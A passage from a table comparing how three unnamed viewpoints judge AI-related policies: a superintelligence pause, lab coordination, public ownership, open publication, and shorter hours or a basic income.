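| Ban or pause on superintelligence | Opposes it as another fetter | Can accept it if people may still adapt existing models | Favours it, especially with a treaty |
| Permission for labs to coordinate | Opposes an agreement to slow down | Sees little benefit and a risk of higher prices | Favours it with outside enforcement, but prefers a law |
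| Public ownership | Favours it if it pools work and has enough money | Favours it if the public can choose better uses | Ends the race between the labs it covers, but may move it to states |
| Open publication | Favours it if someone still pays for research | Favours it, with public computing power | Favours it for safety research, but not for dangerous models |
| Shorter hours or a basic income | Favours them where dearer labour speeds up automation | Favours them strongly | Sees little direct effect, and a risk of more demand for AI |
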